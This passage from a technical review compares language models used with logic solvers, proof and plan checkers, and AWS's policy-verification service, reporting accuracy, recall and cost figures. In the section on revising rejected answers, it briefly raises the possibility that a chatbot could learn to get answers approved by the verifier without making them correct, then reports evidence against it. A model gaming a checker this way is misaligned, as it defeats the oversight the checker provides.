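Rows for different systems are not directly comparable, because the papers used different samples and prompts. Logic-LM's headline gain of 18.4% over chain of thought is a relative figure. With GPT-4, the average gain was about five percentage points, because a loss of nearly 16 points on PrOntoQA offset much of the improvement on other benchmarks. On AR-LSAT, only a third of GPT-4's translations ran, so most of the answers in the "solver" column came from chain of thought.

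Olausson and colleagues also tested whether writing formulas helps by itself. When the model translated the problem and then drew the conclusion without Prover9, it did no better than when asked for the answer directly, so the gains came from the solver.

Ye and colleagues offer one of the few comparisons with trained systems. On two reasoning tests, AR-LSAT and BoardgameQA, SatLM beat the best earlier models, which other researchers had trained on those datasets. But SatLM scored only 37.4% on AR-LSAT, even with voting.

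### What a solver adds to a strong reasoning model

The models in those studies predate the reasoning training that laboratories now do routinely. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) repeated the comparison with four strong models from 2025.

Each method gets a single attempt. With chain of thought, the model reasons once and gives one answer. With the solver, the model translates the problem into formulas once, a fixed program converts them into the solver's syntax, and the solver runs once. If the solver rejects the translation, the system picks an answer at random. The comparison leaves out repair and voting to isolate the solver's contribution, since both require extra computation and similar techniques could also improve chain of thought.

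The table gives accuracy without and then with a solver, averaged over three runs.

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43% → 98.66% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.67% | +0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40% → 98.66% | 100% → 100% | 99.67% → 98.67% | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.87% → 98.61% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.33% | +0.36 |
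| GPT-5 | 98.60% → 98.66% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.56% | −0.13 |

The solver changed each model's average accuracy by less than one point. All four models did slightly worse with it on LogicalDeduction, although one point on that test equals only three puzzles. Wang and colleagues attribute the change since 2023 to reasoning training. They add that the tests may have become too easy or too familiar. All three tests had been public for years.

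On ProofWriter, all four models score almost exactly 98.66% with a solver, or 592 of 600 problems, which suggests that the pipeline fails on the same eight problems whichever model translates them. GPT-5 reached 99.57% by chain of thought when its prompt included worked examples, so a model can solve at least some of the eight. One possible cause is Prolog, which the pipeline uses for this test. Prolog's form of negation treats an unprovable statement as false, while ProofWriter treats it as unknown.

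The solver's prompts included three worked examples, while the main chain-of-thought prompts had none. Adding examples to the chain-of-thought prompts changed accuracy by about one point at most, in either direction, so this difference doesn't affect the overall result.

### Longer problems

A model that already scores 99% on a test has little room to improve, so Wang and colleagues generated harder problems. A program built a chain of deductions of the required length, measured as the minimum number of steps needed to reach the answer. A prover then confirmed the answer, and a language model turned the formulas into a short story about, for example, a baker.

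| Steps needed | Chain of thought | With solver | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 0.7 |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 0.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 5.3 |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 8.3 |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 14.3 |

The solver pipeline and chain of thought perform equally well on problems that take up to five reasoning steps, the maximum in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver pipeline keeps 76.7% of its initial accuracy, compared with 62.2% for chain of thought.

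The solver's deductions are as reliable at 17 steps as at two, so the decline from 96.0% to 73.7% must come from the translation. On the longest problems, the pipeline was right 98% of the time when the correct answer was "undetermined", but only about 57% of the time when it was "true" or "false". Mismatched names would produce this pattern, because one mismatch anywhere in the chain turns a definite answer into "undetermined". A model that translated each needed statement correctly 97% of the time would get all of a 15-statement chain right only 63% of the time.

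Chain of thought shows the same imbalance, but worse, scoring 94% on the undetermined problems and about 36% on the rest. To find out why, Wang and colleagues had four language models classify a sample of GPT-5's wrong answers. Of 40 from the longest problems, 33 contained faulty reasoning, two relied on invented facts and five were empty or incoherent. If the same share of all wrong answers at this length were empty or incoherent, fixing those could recover up to five points, so faulty logic may not explain the whole gap.

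Adding rules that didn't lead to the answer also hurt chain of thought more than the solver pipeline. On problems of six to nine steps, as the researchers added more of these rules, chain of thought's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0%, while the pipeline's fell from 86.7% to 83.7%. Adding copies of the facts with other people's names made little difference to either method.

These problems began as formulas, which may make them unusually easy to translate back. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the solver's advantage as an upper bound. The problems' sentences are also short and plain. Newer models have overtaken all four models in the main comparison, so the length at which chain of thought starts to fall behind has probably increased.

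### Formulas that fail and formulas that mislead

Translation errors come in two kinds. The solver rejects some formulas outright, because of a missing bracket or because the model has used one symbol in two incompatible ways. Other formulas run but mean something different from the original sentence. The 2023 studies give several examples of the second kind:

- **Unstated facts.** A rule says that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. The model never writes that Harry is a person, so the rule doesn't apply to him.
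- **Merged properties.** The model turns "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, and the solver can no longer derive that the man was German.
- **Reversed relations.** The model confuses "above" with "below" and writes the wrong inequality.

The first two, like the mismatched names in the concert puzzle, remove information and push the answer towards "undetermined". A reversed relation adds false information and can produce a wrong "true" or "false", but this seems to be rarer. When Olausson and colleagues ran GPT-4 on FOLIO, the solver pipeline's "true" and "false" answers were right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But the pipeline found only 60% of the true and false cases, while chain of thought found 75%. Users therefore have good reason to trust the pipeline's "true" or "false" more than its "undetermined".

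The two methods also often failed on different problems. At least one method was wrong on 74 problems, but both were wrong on only 21, of which 16 were ambiguous or faulty. Running both and flagging disagreements would catch many of the errors.

As models grow, the solver rejects fewer of their formulas, and a larger share of the errors comes from valid formulas that misstate the problem. In the same study, 38% of StarCoder+'s translations contained syntax errors, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues found that models with 1 to 4 billion parameters often failed to write valid formulas, while most of those with 14 to 32 billion rarely failed, so their remaining errors were mainly errors of meaning.

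Factors other than size also matter. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters produced almost no valid formulas, because they kept trying to solve the problem in prose when the prompt asked only for a translation. The next table, which again lists accuracy without and then with a solver, includes a more striking case.

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
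| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% → 95.0% | 95.6% → 97.6% | 86.3% → 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.5% → 88.8% | 98.8% → 89.6% | 89.0% → 80.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.8% → 45.0% | 99.6% → 59.0% | 98.0% → 74.0% |

GPT-5-nano reasons almost perfectly by itself, but with a solver it does only slightly better than guessing on the first two tests. Reasoning and translating problems into logic are evidently separate skills. If the solver rejected most of the formulas, falling back on chain of thought, as Logic-LM does, would have prevented much of this drop in accuracy. It would not have helped with formulas that ran but were wrong.

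The table also qualifies the study's conclusion that mid-sized open models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, nearly match GPT-5 as translators. When rejected formulas are counted too, Qwen3-32B is still only two to four points behind GPT-5 on each test, but Gemma 3 27B is 10 to 19 points behind.

### A small translator in an easier notation

Using a familiar notation can partly make up for a model's weakness. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a research competition on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters translates the sentences into formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, which is much more common in training text than Prover9's syntax. A simple program then converts the formulas to that syntax. The model translates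 one sentence at a time and is given the names it has already used, which helps keep them consistent.

On 500 syllogisms, accuracy varied greatly with the division of labour:

- The full system was right 95.8% of the time.
- When the model wrote Prover9's syntax directly, accuracy fell to 86.0%, and 18% of the formulas had syntax errors.
- When the model wrote the formulas and then judged them itself, it reached 79.2%.
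- When the model judged the English argument with no formulas, it reached 84.2%.

Translating the whole argument in one step also gave 95.8%, so the list of names made no difference with arguments this short. The list might matter more in a problem with 15 steps.

The competition focused on the content effect, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds plausible. The solver reduced this effect from 14.7 points to 2.3. Prover9 treats "computer" as an arbitrary symbol, so plausibility can influence the result only through the translation. Removing each premise in turn and using the solver to check whether the proof still works also identified the relevant premises more accurately than asking the model to pick them out. Even so, the system ranked 19th of 35 on the main task, with 95.3% accuracy.

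Of its 21 errors on the 500 syllogisms, only two were plainly bad translations. In one, the model translated "not computers" as a new predicate, *noncomputer*, which had no connection to *computer* in the premises. Ten errors came from wrong labels in the dataset. The other nine depended on the type of logic or on how one reads the English. For example, "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean that some flowers are not plants or that none are.

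### Repairing a translation or making several

Error messages help a model repair formulas that the solver rejects, but they don't show whether a formula has the right meaning. When Pan and colleagues tested this kind of repair on FOLIO, the share of GPT-4's translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. With GPT-3.5, the share rose from 66.7% to 84.3% and accuracy rose by 2.5 points. After the first rounds of repair, the share that ran kept rising, but overall accuracy levelled off.

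*Beyond Self-Refinement* (2026) compares repair with choosing among several translations, also using GPT-4 and Prover9 on FOLIO. Repair did not improve accuracy, which stayed at 77.94%. Selecting between the original and repaired formulas reached 79.90%, as did combining several versions while taking their uncertainty into account. If the test used the standard set of 204 FOLIO problems, as the percentages suggest, the improvement is four problems, too few to settle which approach is better.

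The study's highest score, 84.31%, came from a method that writes several chains of thought and converts each into formulas. The score is pass@3, which counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts is right. Random guessing among "true", "false" and "uncertain" would give an ordinary accuracy of 33% and a pass@3 of 70%. The result shows that a correct translation was often among the three, but it doesn't show that the system could identify it, so a user with three different answers and no answer key would still have to pick one.

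Neither approach checks the formulas against the original text. People can do that, but it takes time and some knowledge of logic. The effort is easier to justify when the same rules apply to many cases, as a company's policies do, because their translation needs checking only once.

### Choosing the solver and training the translator

Logic-LM's designers chose the notation for each test. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) have the model select it instead. The model splits the input into separate questions and assigns each to one of four types. The system then sends each question to the matching solver, and the model writes the formulas for that solver.

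GPT-4o had little trouble choosing a solver, picking the expected one 98.0% of the time on a mixture of five datasets. The whole system answered 92.1% of the problems correctly, compared with 75.1% for the best method without a solver. Accuracy fell to 29.0% when solvers were chosen at random. The solver's lead was smaller on a more practical task in the mixture, matching patients to clinical trials, at 82.3% against 78.0%. On FOLIO, which uses more natural English, the solver version scored 69.1%, lower than the 76.0% for direct answering.

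GPT-4o predates today's reasoning models, so the 17-point lead may not apply to them. The DeepSeek-V3.1 results are even harder to interpret. When asked directly, it scored 7.8% on PrOntoQA, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests a problem with how it gave its answers or how the researchers extracted them.

Xu and colleagues tested smaller models, which translated poorly, mostly because they wrote invalid formulas. They then fine-tuned these models on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations. The fine-tuned models still used the solver, but its results did not provide the training signal, so this differs from training through the layer. The table gives accuracy on the mixed set.

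| Model | With solver, untrained | With solver, fine-tuned | Best result without solver or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 50.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 26.2% | 59.6% | 56.0% |

Fine-tuning added more than 30 points each time, far more than the repair or voting described above. Yet two of the three models would still have done better by answering directly, with no solver or fine-tuning. Only the model specialised for programming did better with both. Kartáč and colleagues got good results without fine-tuning from a model about half the size, but their model was newer, the sentences were easier and the notation was more familiar.

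### Training a model to imitate a solver

A developer can also use the solver only to generate training data, and then run the model without it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) do this with LoGiPT in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*. They wanted to avoid formulas that the solver rejects, which were a serious problem for the open models of the time. Vicuna-13B, one of these models, produced ProofWriter translations that ran only 17% of the time.

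They built the training data and the model as follows:

1. GPT-4 translates the training problems into formulas, and the researchers discard those that the solver cannot run.
2. A modified version of the solver Pyke prints every step it takes, including the rule it applies, the name it substitutes for x and the new fact it obtains.
3. An open model with 13 billion parameters learns to write the formulas and this whole record from the English text, ending with a list of every derived fact.
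4. The model then compares the question with the list and answers "true", "false" or "unknown".

For the concert puzzle, the record would show the first rule being applied to Rosa, which adds SpeaksItalian(rosa), and then the second, which adds ¬MissedConcert(rosa). No solver runs when the model answers. LoGiPT is therefore a form of end-to-end training in which the model learns from a symbolic procedure.

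The best LoGiPT model, built on CodeLlama-13B, scored 89.5% on ProofWriter. CodeLlama-13B without this training scored 36.0% with chain of thought, and Logic-LM with the much larger GPT-4 scored 79.7%. On PrOntoQA, the LoGiPT models reached about 96%, a little below GPT-4's 98.8% with chain of thought.

Feng and colleagues conclude that their model, LoGiPT, outperforms systems that call a solver, but the comparison is uneven. They trained LoGiPT on 41,433 ProofWriter problems of the same kind as the test problems, while Logic-LM's prompt contained a handful of examples. LINC and SatLM had also scored at least 98% on ProofWriter without training for the task, though on different samples and perhaps easier versions of the dataset.

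Imitation also gives up the solver's guarantee. LoGiPT's record looks like a solver's output, but the model predicts it one token at a time and could list a "new fact" that doesn't follow from any rule. A related reason Chen prefers a separate solver to logic built into a network is that the solver's chain of reasoning is easier to interpret. LoGiPT's fixed format would let a short program check each deduction, which is harder with ordinary prose, but the check would still miss a mistranslated premise.

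General reasoning training has since made this specialised training less necessary for short problems. GPT-5 scores 98.6% on ProofWriter using chain of thought, without a solver or fine-tuning by the user.

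## Checking answers against written rules in business and tax law

Once people have checked the translation of a leave policy or a tax statute into logic, a model only has to translate the facts of each new case. Amazon sells a service that works this way, and researchers have tested a similar design on US tax law. Amazon's service rarely approves a wrong answer, but in its developers' main test it failed to confirm most of the right ones. In the tax tests, the best results came when people had translated the statutes by hand.

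### From a policy document to logical rules

Automated Reasoning checks, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), compare a chatbot's answers with a company's own rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the design. The service splits a policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and logical rules. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing in different passages, which guards against the mismatched names that make solvers fail on longer problems.

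AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* includes this rule about parental leave:

isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

Each variable has a description in plain English, which the model uses when it translates a question. If the description of tenureMonths includes an instruction to convert years to months, the model can turn "2 years" into 24. AWS considers these descriptions the most important influence on translation accuracy.

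Reviewers can read the rules as if-then sentences, each linked to the statements in the document that support it. They can also save test questions with the verdicts they expect. AWS explains that a solver also generates situations that the rules allow, and the reviewer approves or rejects each one. This tests the rules separately from the translation of questions.

The parental leave rule shows why this helps. It makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible, but it doesn't exclude anyone else. The solver could therefore produce a part-time employee who is eligible. A reviewer who knows that the company gives leave only to full-time staff would reject this, and the policy would need a second rule:

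eligibleForParentalLeave → isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, try to make translating rules into formulas safer. A model writes several candidate formulas for a rule, and a solver orders them by strictness. The search starts from a strict formula and moves to a looser one only if a model confirms that the extra situations it allows satisfy the original sentence. In 20 cases that experts judged, every formula chosen this way was safe to enforce, while the most common translation was unsafe in a quarter of them. Manual checks of suspicious results among 152 further statements found three unsafe choices. If the model wrongly rejects a looser formula, the chosen one is too strict, which is inconvenient but lets no violation through.

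### Three answers about parental leave

To check an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a claim. A solver compares the translations, and by default all three must agree. It then tests the claim against the premises and the rules. With both leave rules in place, three answers would come out as follows:

- **Allowed.** A full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about leave, and the chatbot replies that they qualify. The first rule makes this claim true, so the verdict is "valid".
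- **Forbidden.** The chatbot tells a part-time employee with 18 months' service that they qualify. This contradicts the second rule, so the verdict is "invalid". Without the second rule, the service would not have caught the error.
- **Unclear.** A full-time employee doesn't mention their length of service, and the chatbot replies that they qualify. That would be true after 18 months and false after six, so the verdict is "satisfiable". The service returns a scenario of each kind, and the chatbot can use them to add the missing condition.

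The remaining verdicts mean that something prevented a normal check. "Impossible" means that the premises contradict the rules or one another. "Translation ambiguous" means that the three models' translations differed, and "no translations" means that some of the text didn't match any variable. "Too complex" means that the input exceeded the service's limits.

The solver is most useful when several rules interact. In An and colleagues' example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly replies that this is not enough. The total is $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, but visitors can also buy credits worth $1 for 60 cents each. Using credits reduces the discount, yet 15 of them bring the total down to about $35.34. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while two Claude models, including Opus 4.1 in reasoning mode, accepted the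 chatbot's answer.

A "valid" verdict covers only what the variables record. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the claim may be judged valid. The three models can also all make the same mistake. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong translation can produce the same verdict as the right one.

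The service reports its findings and leaves the company's software to decide whether to show the answer. A newer AWS product, Greenlight, blocks AI agents from taking actions that would break a company's rules, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### What a soundness of 99% leaves out

An and colleagues tested the service on 377 valid answers and 186 others, most of which they had made by altering valid ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran each answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the translated rules. The table compares the service with LINC and with language models that read the policy and judged the answer directly.

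| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Approvals that were right | Valid answers approved | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Model as judge, three verdicts agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
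| LINC | 75 | 1 | 98.7% | 6.6% | 99.9% |

Of the answers the service approved, 94.4% were valid, a measure usually called precision. Its soundness was higher, at 99.4%, because An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of *all* decisions that were wrong approvals, so every refusal improves it. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved 179 answers at random, as many as the service did, would score about 96.5%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. They chose it because companies that run chatbots wanted to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval.

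The service's recall, the share of valid answers it approves, was only 14.9%, so it failed to confirm 962 of 1,131 valid answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved almost four times as many valid answers, and its precision, the share of approvals that were right, was only 1.7 points lower. That gap could easily be due to chance, since the service approved only 179 answers. Without the requirement that three translations agree, the service did about as well as three unanimous model judges, which suggests that it made few wrong approvals largely because it approved answers cautiously.

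Better models have also narrowed the gap. In the first version of the paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, and 88.2% of its approvals were right, compared with 92.6% for the service. The two test sets differ slightly, but today's models are much stronger than either judge, so the service's lead may have disappeared.

Having people review the translated rules seems to help. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of review raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The reviewers had used about two-thirds of the test questions during their work, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. They found, for example, that the translated rules contradicted each other for passengers the airline had denied boarding, and the service returned "impossible". The policy's general rule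 denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage made an exception for those denied boarding.

A chatbot can also use the service's feedback to revise a rejected answer. On reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service approved from 9% to 46%. The chatbot could have learned to get answers approved without making them correct, but a test on 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents is evidence against this. After up to ten rounds, the service approved an answer to one of these questions, while the model judges tested in the same way approved answers to between nine and all 14.

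Amazon's advertising does not mention the low recall. The launch announcement, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not explain how the company measured the 99%. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' test, the strictest setting detected 14.9% of the correct responses and correctly classified 42.4% of all answers.

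### Computing tax with a logic program

Amazon's service checks an answer that a chatbot has already written. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, use a logic program to compute the answer itself. Their test consists of 100 invented cases under nine lightly edited sections of the US federal tax code. Each case asks how much tax someone owes, and the result must be right to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods:

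- In direct answering, the model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax.
- In the second method, the model translates the facts and the relevant statutes into Prolog, and the program calculates the tax.
- In the third, people have already translated the statutes, and the model translates only the facts. Its prompt includes five similar cases that people have also translated.

The two Prolog methods abstain when the program fails or takes longer than ten seconds.

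Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the mistakes would cost. Overstating the tax costs the amount overpaid. Understating it by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the amount owed costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Smaller shortfalls cost nothing, and an abstention costs $270, the average American's expense for filing a return. For someone who owes $30,000, a result of $31,000 would cost $1,000, one of $20,000 would cost $2,000, and one of $26,000 would cost nothing. The average over all cases is the break-even price for a company that pays for its own mistakes, ignoring the small cost of running the model.

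The table gives the number of right and wrong answers and the average cost per case. The system abstained on the rest.

| Model | Direct answer | Model translates statutes and facts | People translated the statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong, $533 | 39 right, 31 wrong, $229 | 87 right, 8 wrong, $248 |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong, $6,432 | 75 right, 15 wrong, $47 | 81 right, 13 wrong, $60 |
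| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 right, 26 wrong, $304 | 38 right, 10 wrong, $250 | 40 right, 16 wrong, $379 |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong, $299 | 53 right, 13 wrong, $123 | 86 right, 9 wrong, $16 |

GPT-5 gave 23 fewer correct answers when it translated everything into programs itself than when it answered directly, but the average cost fell by more than half. Its mistakes cost about $1,250 each when it answered directly and about $240 each when it used programs. A few very large errors can dominate such averages, and the 90% margin of error for GPT-5's average cost when answering directly is $288, almost as large as the cost itself.

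With statutes that people had translated, GPT-5's average cost was only $15.78, including $13.50 from abstentions. Nine of its 95 answers were still wrong, but they cost only about $25 each under a formula that ignores modest underpayments. A tax authority might judge those errors more strictly. The scoring also favors this method, because the correct answers come from the same translated statutes that the system uses.

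DeepSeek-R1 did worse with these statutes than when it answered directly. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the reasoning training, gave 78 right answers with them. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may teach a model to work through a problem even when it only needs to translate the facts.

A system can also abstain whenever two attempts disagree, which doesn't require a solver. When DeepSeek-R1 answered directly twice and kept only matching results, it gave 66 right and 12 wrong answers at an average cost of $94, its best result with any method. With GPT-4.1, accepting an answer only when direct calculation matched the program built on the translated statutes gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones, but the 53 abstentions brought the average cost to $143. Accepting an answer when two such programs agreed allowed five mistakes but cost only $40 on average.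 The right level of caution therefore depends on how much an abstention costs.

Translating statutes by hand is expensive, but a model may translate them incorrectly. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to translate each policy once. Smaller models then only extracted the facts, and a solver applied the rules. On airline baggage fees, GPT-OSS-120B was right 100% of the time with the translated rules and 38% of the time when it answered directly from the policy. The direct answers averaged only 63 tokens, which left little room for written arithmetic, so the comparison probably overstates the solver's benefit. On a separate set of income tax questions, four models of very different sizes each scored exactly 31% with the translated rules. The most likely explanation is a gap in the rules, which better fact extraction could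 not fix. The solver did not improve results on workplace conduct rules, where the model has to judge whether behaviour is unsafe.

### Changing a rule

If the company reduces the employment required for parental leave from 12 months to six, the policy's owner changes the number in both rules in Amazon's service. If the owner changes only the first, a full-time employee who has worked there for nine months becomes eligible under one rule and ineligible under the other, and the service returns "impossible". After changing both, the owner reruns the saved tests. The verdict for the employee who has worked there for 18 months should stay the same, while the verdict on approving leave after nine months should change from "invalid" to "valid". Applications can keep using the old numbered version of the policy until the new one is ready.

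Adding a condition takes more work. If employees must also give eight weeks' notice, the policy needs a new variable with a clear description. An answer that was "valid" for a full-time employee with 18 months' service would become "satisfiable" until the employee mentions notice. The chatbot also needs the new handbook, or it will keep writing answers under the old rules and the service will reject them.

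A company that puts its policy in a model's prompt can also update the policy without retraining the model, by replacing the text. But it has no solver to work out which answers the change affects, so it has to test the model again. A model that reads the policy from its prompt can also be sensitive to wording. When Nair and colleagues rephrased the baggage questions or added distractions, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 38% to 27% with the policy in its prompt, but only from 100% to 98% with the translated rules.

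A developer who has instead fine-tuned a model to apply the policy from memory has no single number to edit. They need new examples with answers under the amended rule, and have to check after retraining that the model no longer follows the old one. None of these studies amended a rule and compared the three approaches, so the size of the saving is unknown.

A new tax rate may require changing only one line of the program. A new kind of deduction could require new types of facts, and people might have to retranslate some of the example cases that the model imitates. Jurayj and colleagues point to projects that have already turned the French tax code and Canadian policy proposals into programs, which could spread the burden of this work over many users.

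## Checking proposed plans and mathematical proofs

A logic solver computes an answer from facts that the model supplies. Developers can instead have the model propose the whole answer and use a program only to test it. This suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as planning a sequence of actions or proving a theorem. A good checker rejects every wrong answer, but the number of right answers still depends on the model.

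Models have improved enough to change the checker's role. In a recent planning test, the best model, without feedback from a checker, solved slightly more tasks than the best dedicated planning program. In mathematics, general models with access to a proof checker now match systems built specifically to prove theorems.

### One plan and its error report

Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research, has a set of blocks on a table and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it down only on the table or on a block with a clear top. Suppose a green block stands on a red one, and a blue block stands beside them. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on green. A model proposes this plan:

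1. Lift green off red.
2. Put green on the table.
3. Pick up red.
4. Put red on blue.
5. Pick up blue.
6. Put blue on green.

VAL, a program that validates plans, keeps a list of facts about the blocks. For each step in order, it checks that the step's conditions hold and then updates the list. Steps 1 to 4 pass, but step 5 fails because the red block is now on top of the blue one.

A short program adds this error to the next prompt, and the model tries again. If the new plan puts blue on green before moving red, every step passes, the final state matches the goal, and VAL accepts the plan.

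*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed this loop as a general design. The feedback can be a simple rejection, one fault or a list of every fault, and some checkers can also suggest a repair. Several checkers can examine the same plan, for example one for the order of the actions and another for the budget. People help write the rules for each type of task and clarify each request, but they take no part in the rounds of correction.

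Planning programs (planners) can search for a plan without a language model. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner can use orders of magnitude less computation on problems it can handle, but they argue for the loop because many real problems don't fit a planner's notation. For example, a traveller might want to stay within a budget and also see a variety of sights. On a set of such travel requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded only 0.7% of the time, and a loop with up to ten rounds of feedback raised this about sixfold, but only to around 4%.

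### Why a sound checker can still leave a problem unsolved

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Since the system returns only answers the checker accepts, a sound checker prevents it from returning wrong ones, however bad the model's proposals are. But the checker cannot make the model propose a right answer. If every proposal fails, the system keeps generating and checking new ones until it reaches a limit, and the user doesn't learn whether a solution exists.

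*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview on 100 Blocksworld tasks with impossible goals. The model identified 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54, all necessarily wrong. The plan checker VAL would reject those plans, but its rejections would not prove that the tasks were impossible. A solver that searches every possibility can prove this, at least for small problems.

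How often the loop succeeds therefore depends on the model. Szeider compared several models in the coding loop on ten constraint problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved them all in each of three runs, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87%, and models from DeepSeek and xAI solved 80–83%.

When a language model checks its own answer, its approval doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. In an experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise and revise its answers gave worse results than keeping its first answer, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports better results from self-criticism on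 planning tasks, so models may become better at checking their own work.

### The loop with earlier models

The early evidence for LLM-Modulo was that language models planned badly. In an earlier study by the same group, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. Of 50 people who each tried one task, 39 succeeded. The older GPT-3 solved only 20% of tasks after being fine-tuned on 1,000 tasks and their solutions. When the researchers replaced familiar words such as "pick up" with unrelated ones such as "attack", the number of tasks GPT-4 solved without an example in the prompt fell from 210 to one.

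They then took 50 tasks that GPT-4 had failed and sent the model VAL's error reports for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of them, after an average of 3.7 rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues later described this as an improvement to 82%, but 82% is the share of failures that the loop repaired. If it repaired the same share of all GPT-4's failures, the model's overall success rate would be about 88%. When the tasks used the misleading words, the loop repaired only five failures out of 50.

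In 2024, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original 600 tasks at the first attempt, so Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop on harder problems. The table gives o1-preview's results and the total cost of each test.

| Test | Number of tasks | One attempt | Cost | With a checker in the loop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, at least 20 steps | 110 | 23.6% | $52 | 98.2% | $139 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 55 | 12.7% | $43 | 43.6% | $203 |
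| Colouring a network of 20 points | 50 | 64% | $27 | 94% | $56 |
| Travel itineraries | 180 | 10% | $68 | 65% | $432 |
| Trips through ten cities | 200 | 4% | $131 | 15.5% | $535 |

On Blocksworld, the loop cost more in total but less per correct plan, at about $1.29 compared with $2.00. A cheap model with a checker can also compete with a stronger model. On a calendar scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini in a loop of up to 50 rounds scored 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini without a checker scored 94% for $2.70.

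These results don't show how much the error reports helped. The loop gave o1-preview up to seven attempts at each Blocksworld task, and a checker is useful even if it only picks out the attempt that works. If every attempt had an independent 23.6% chance of success, seven attempts without feedback would solve about 85% of the tasks. The real figure would be lower, because some tasks are much harder than others, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not measure it. They also note that OpenAI hid the model's reasoning, so they could not see how it used the reports.

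### Reasoning models against classical planners

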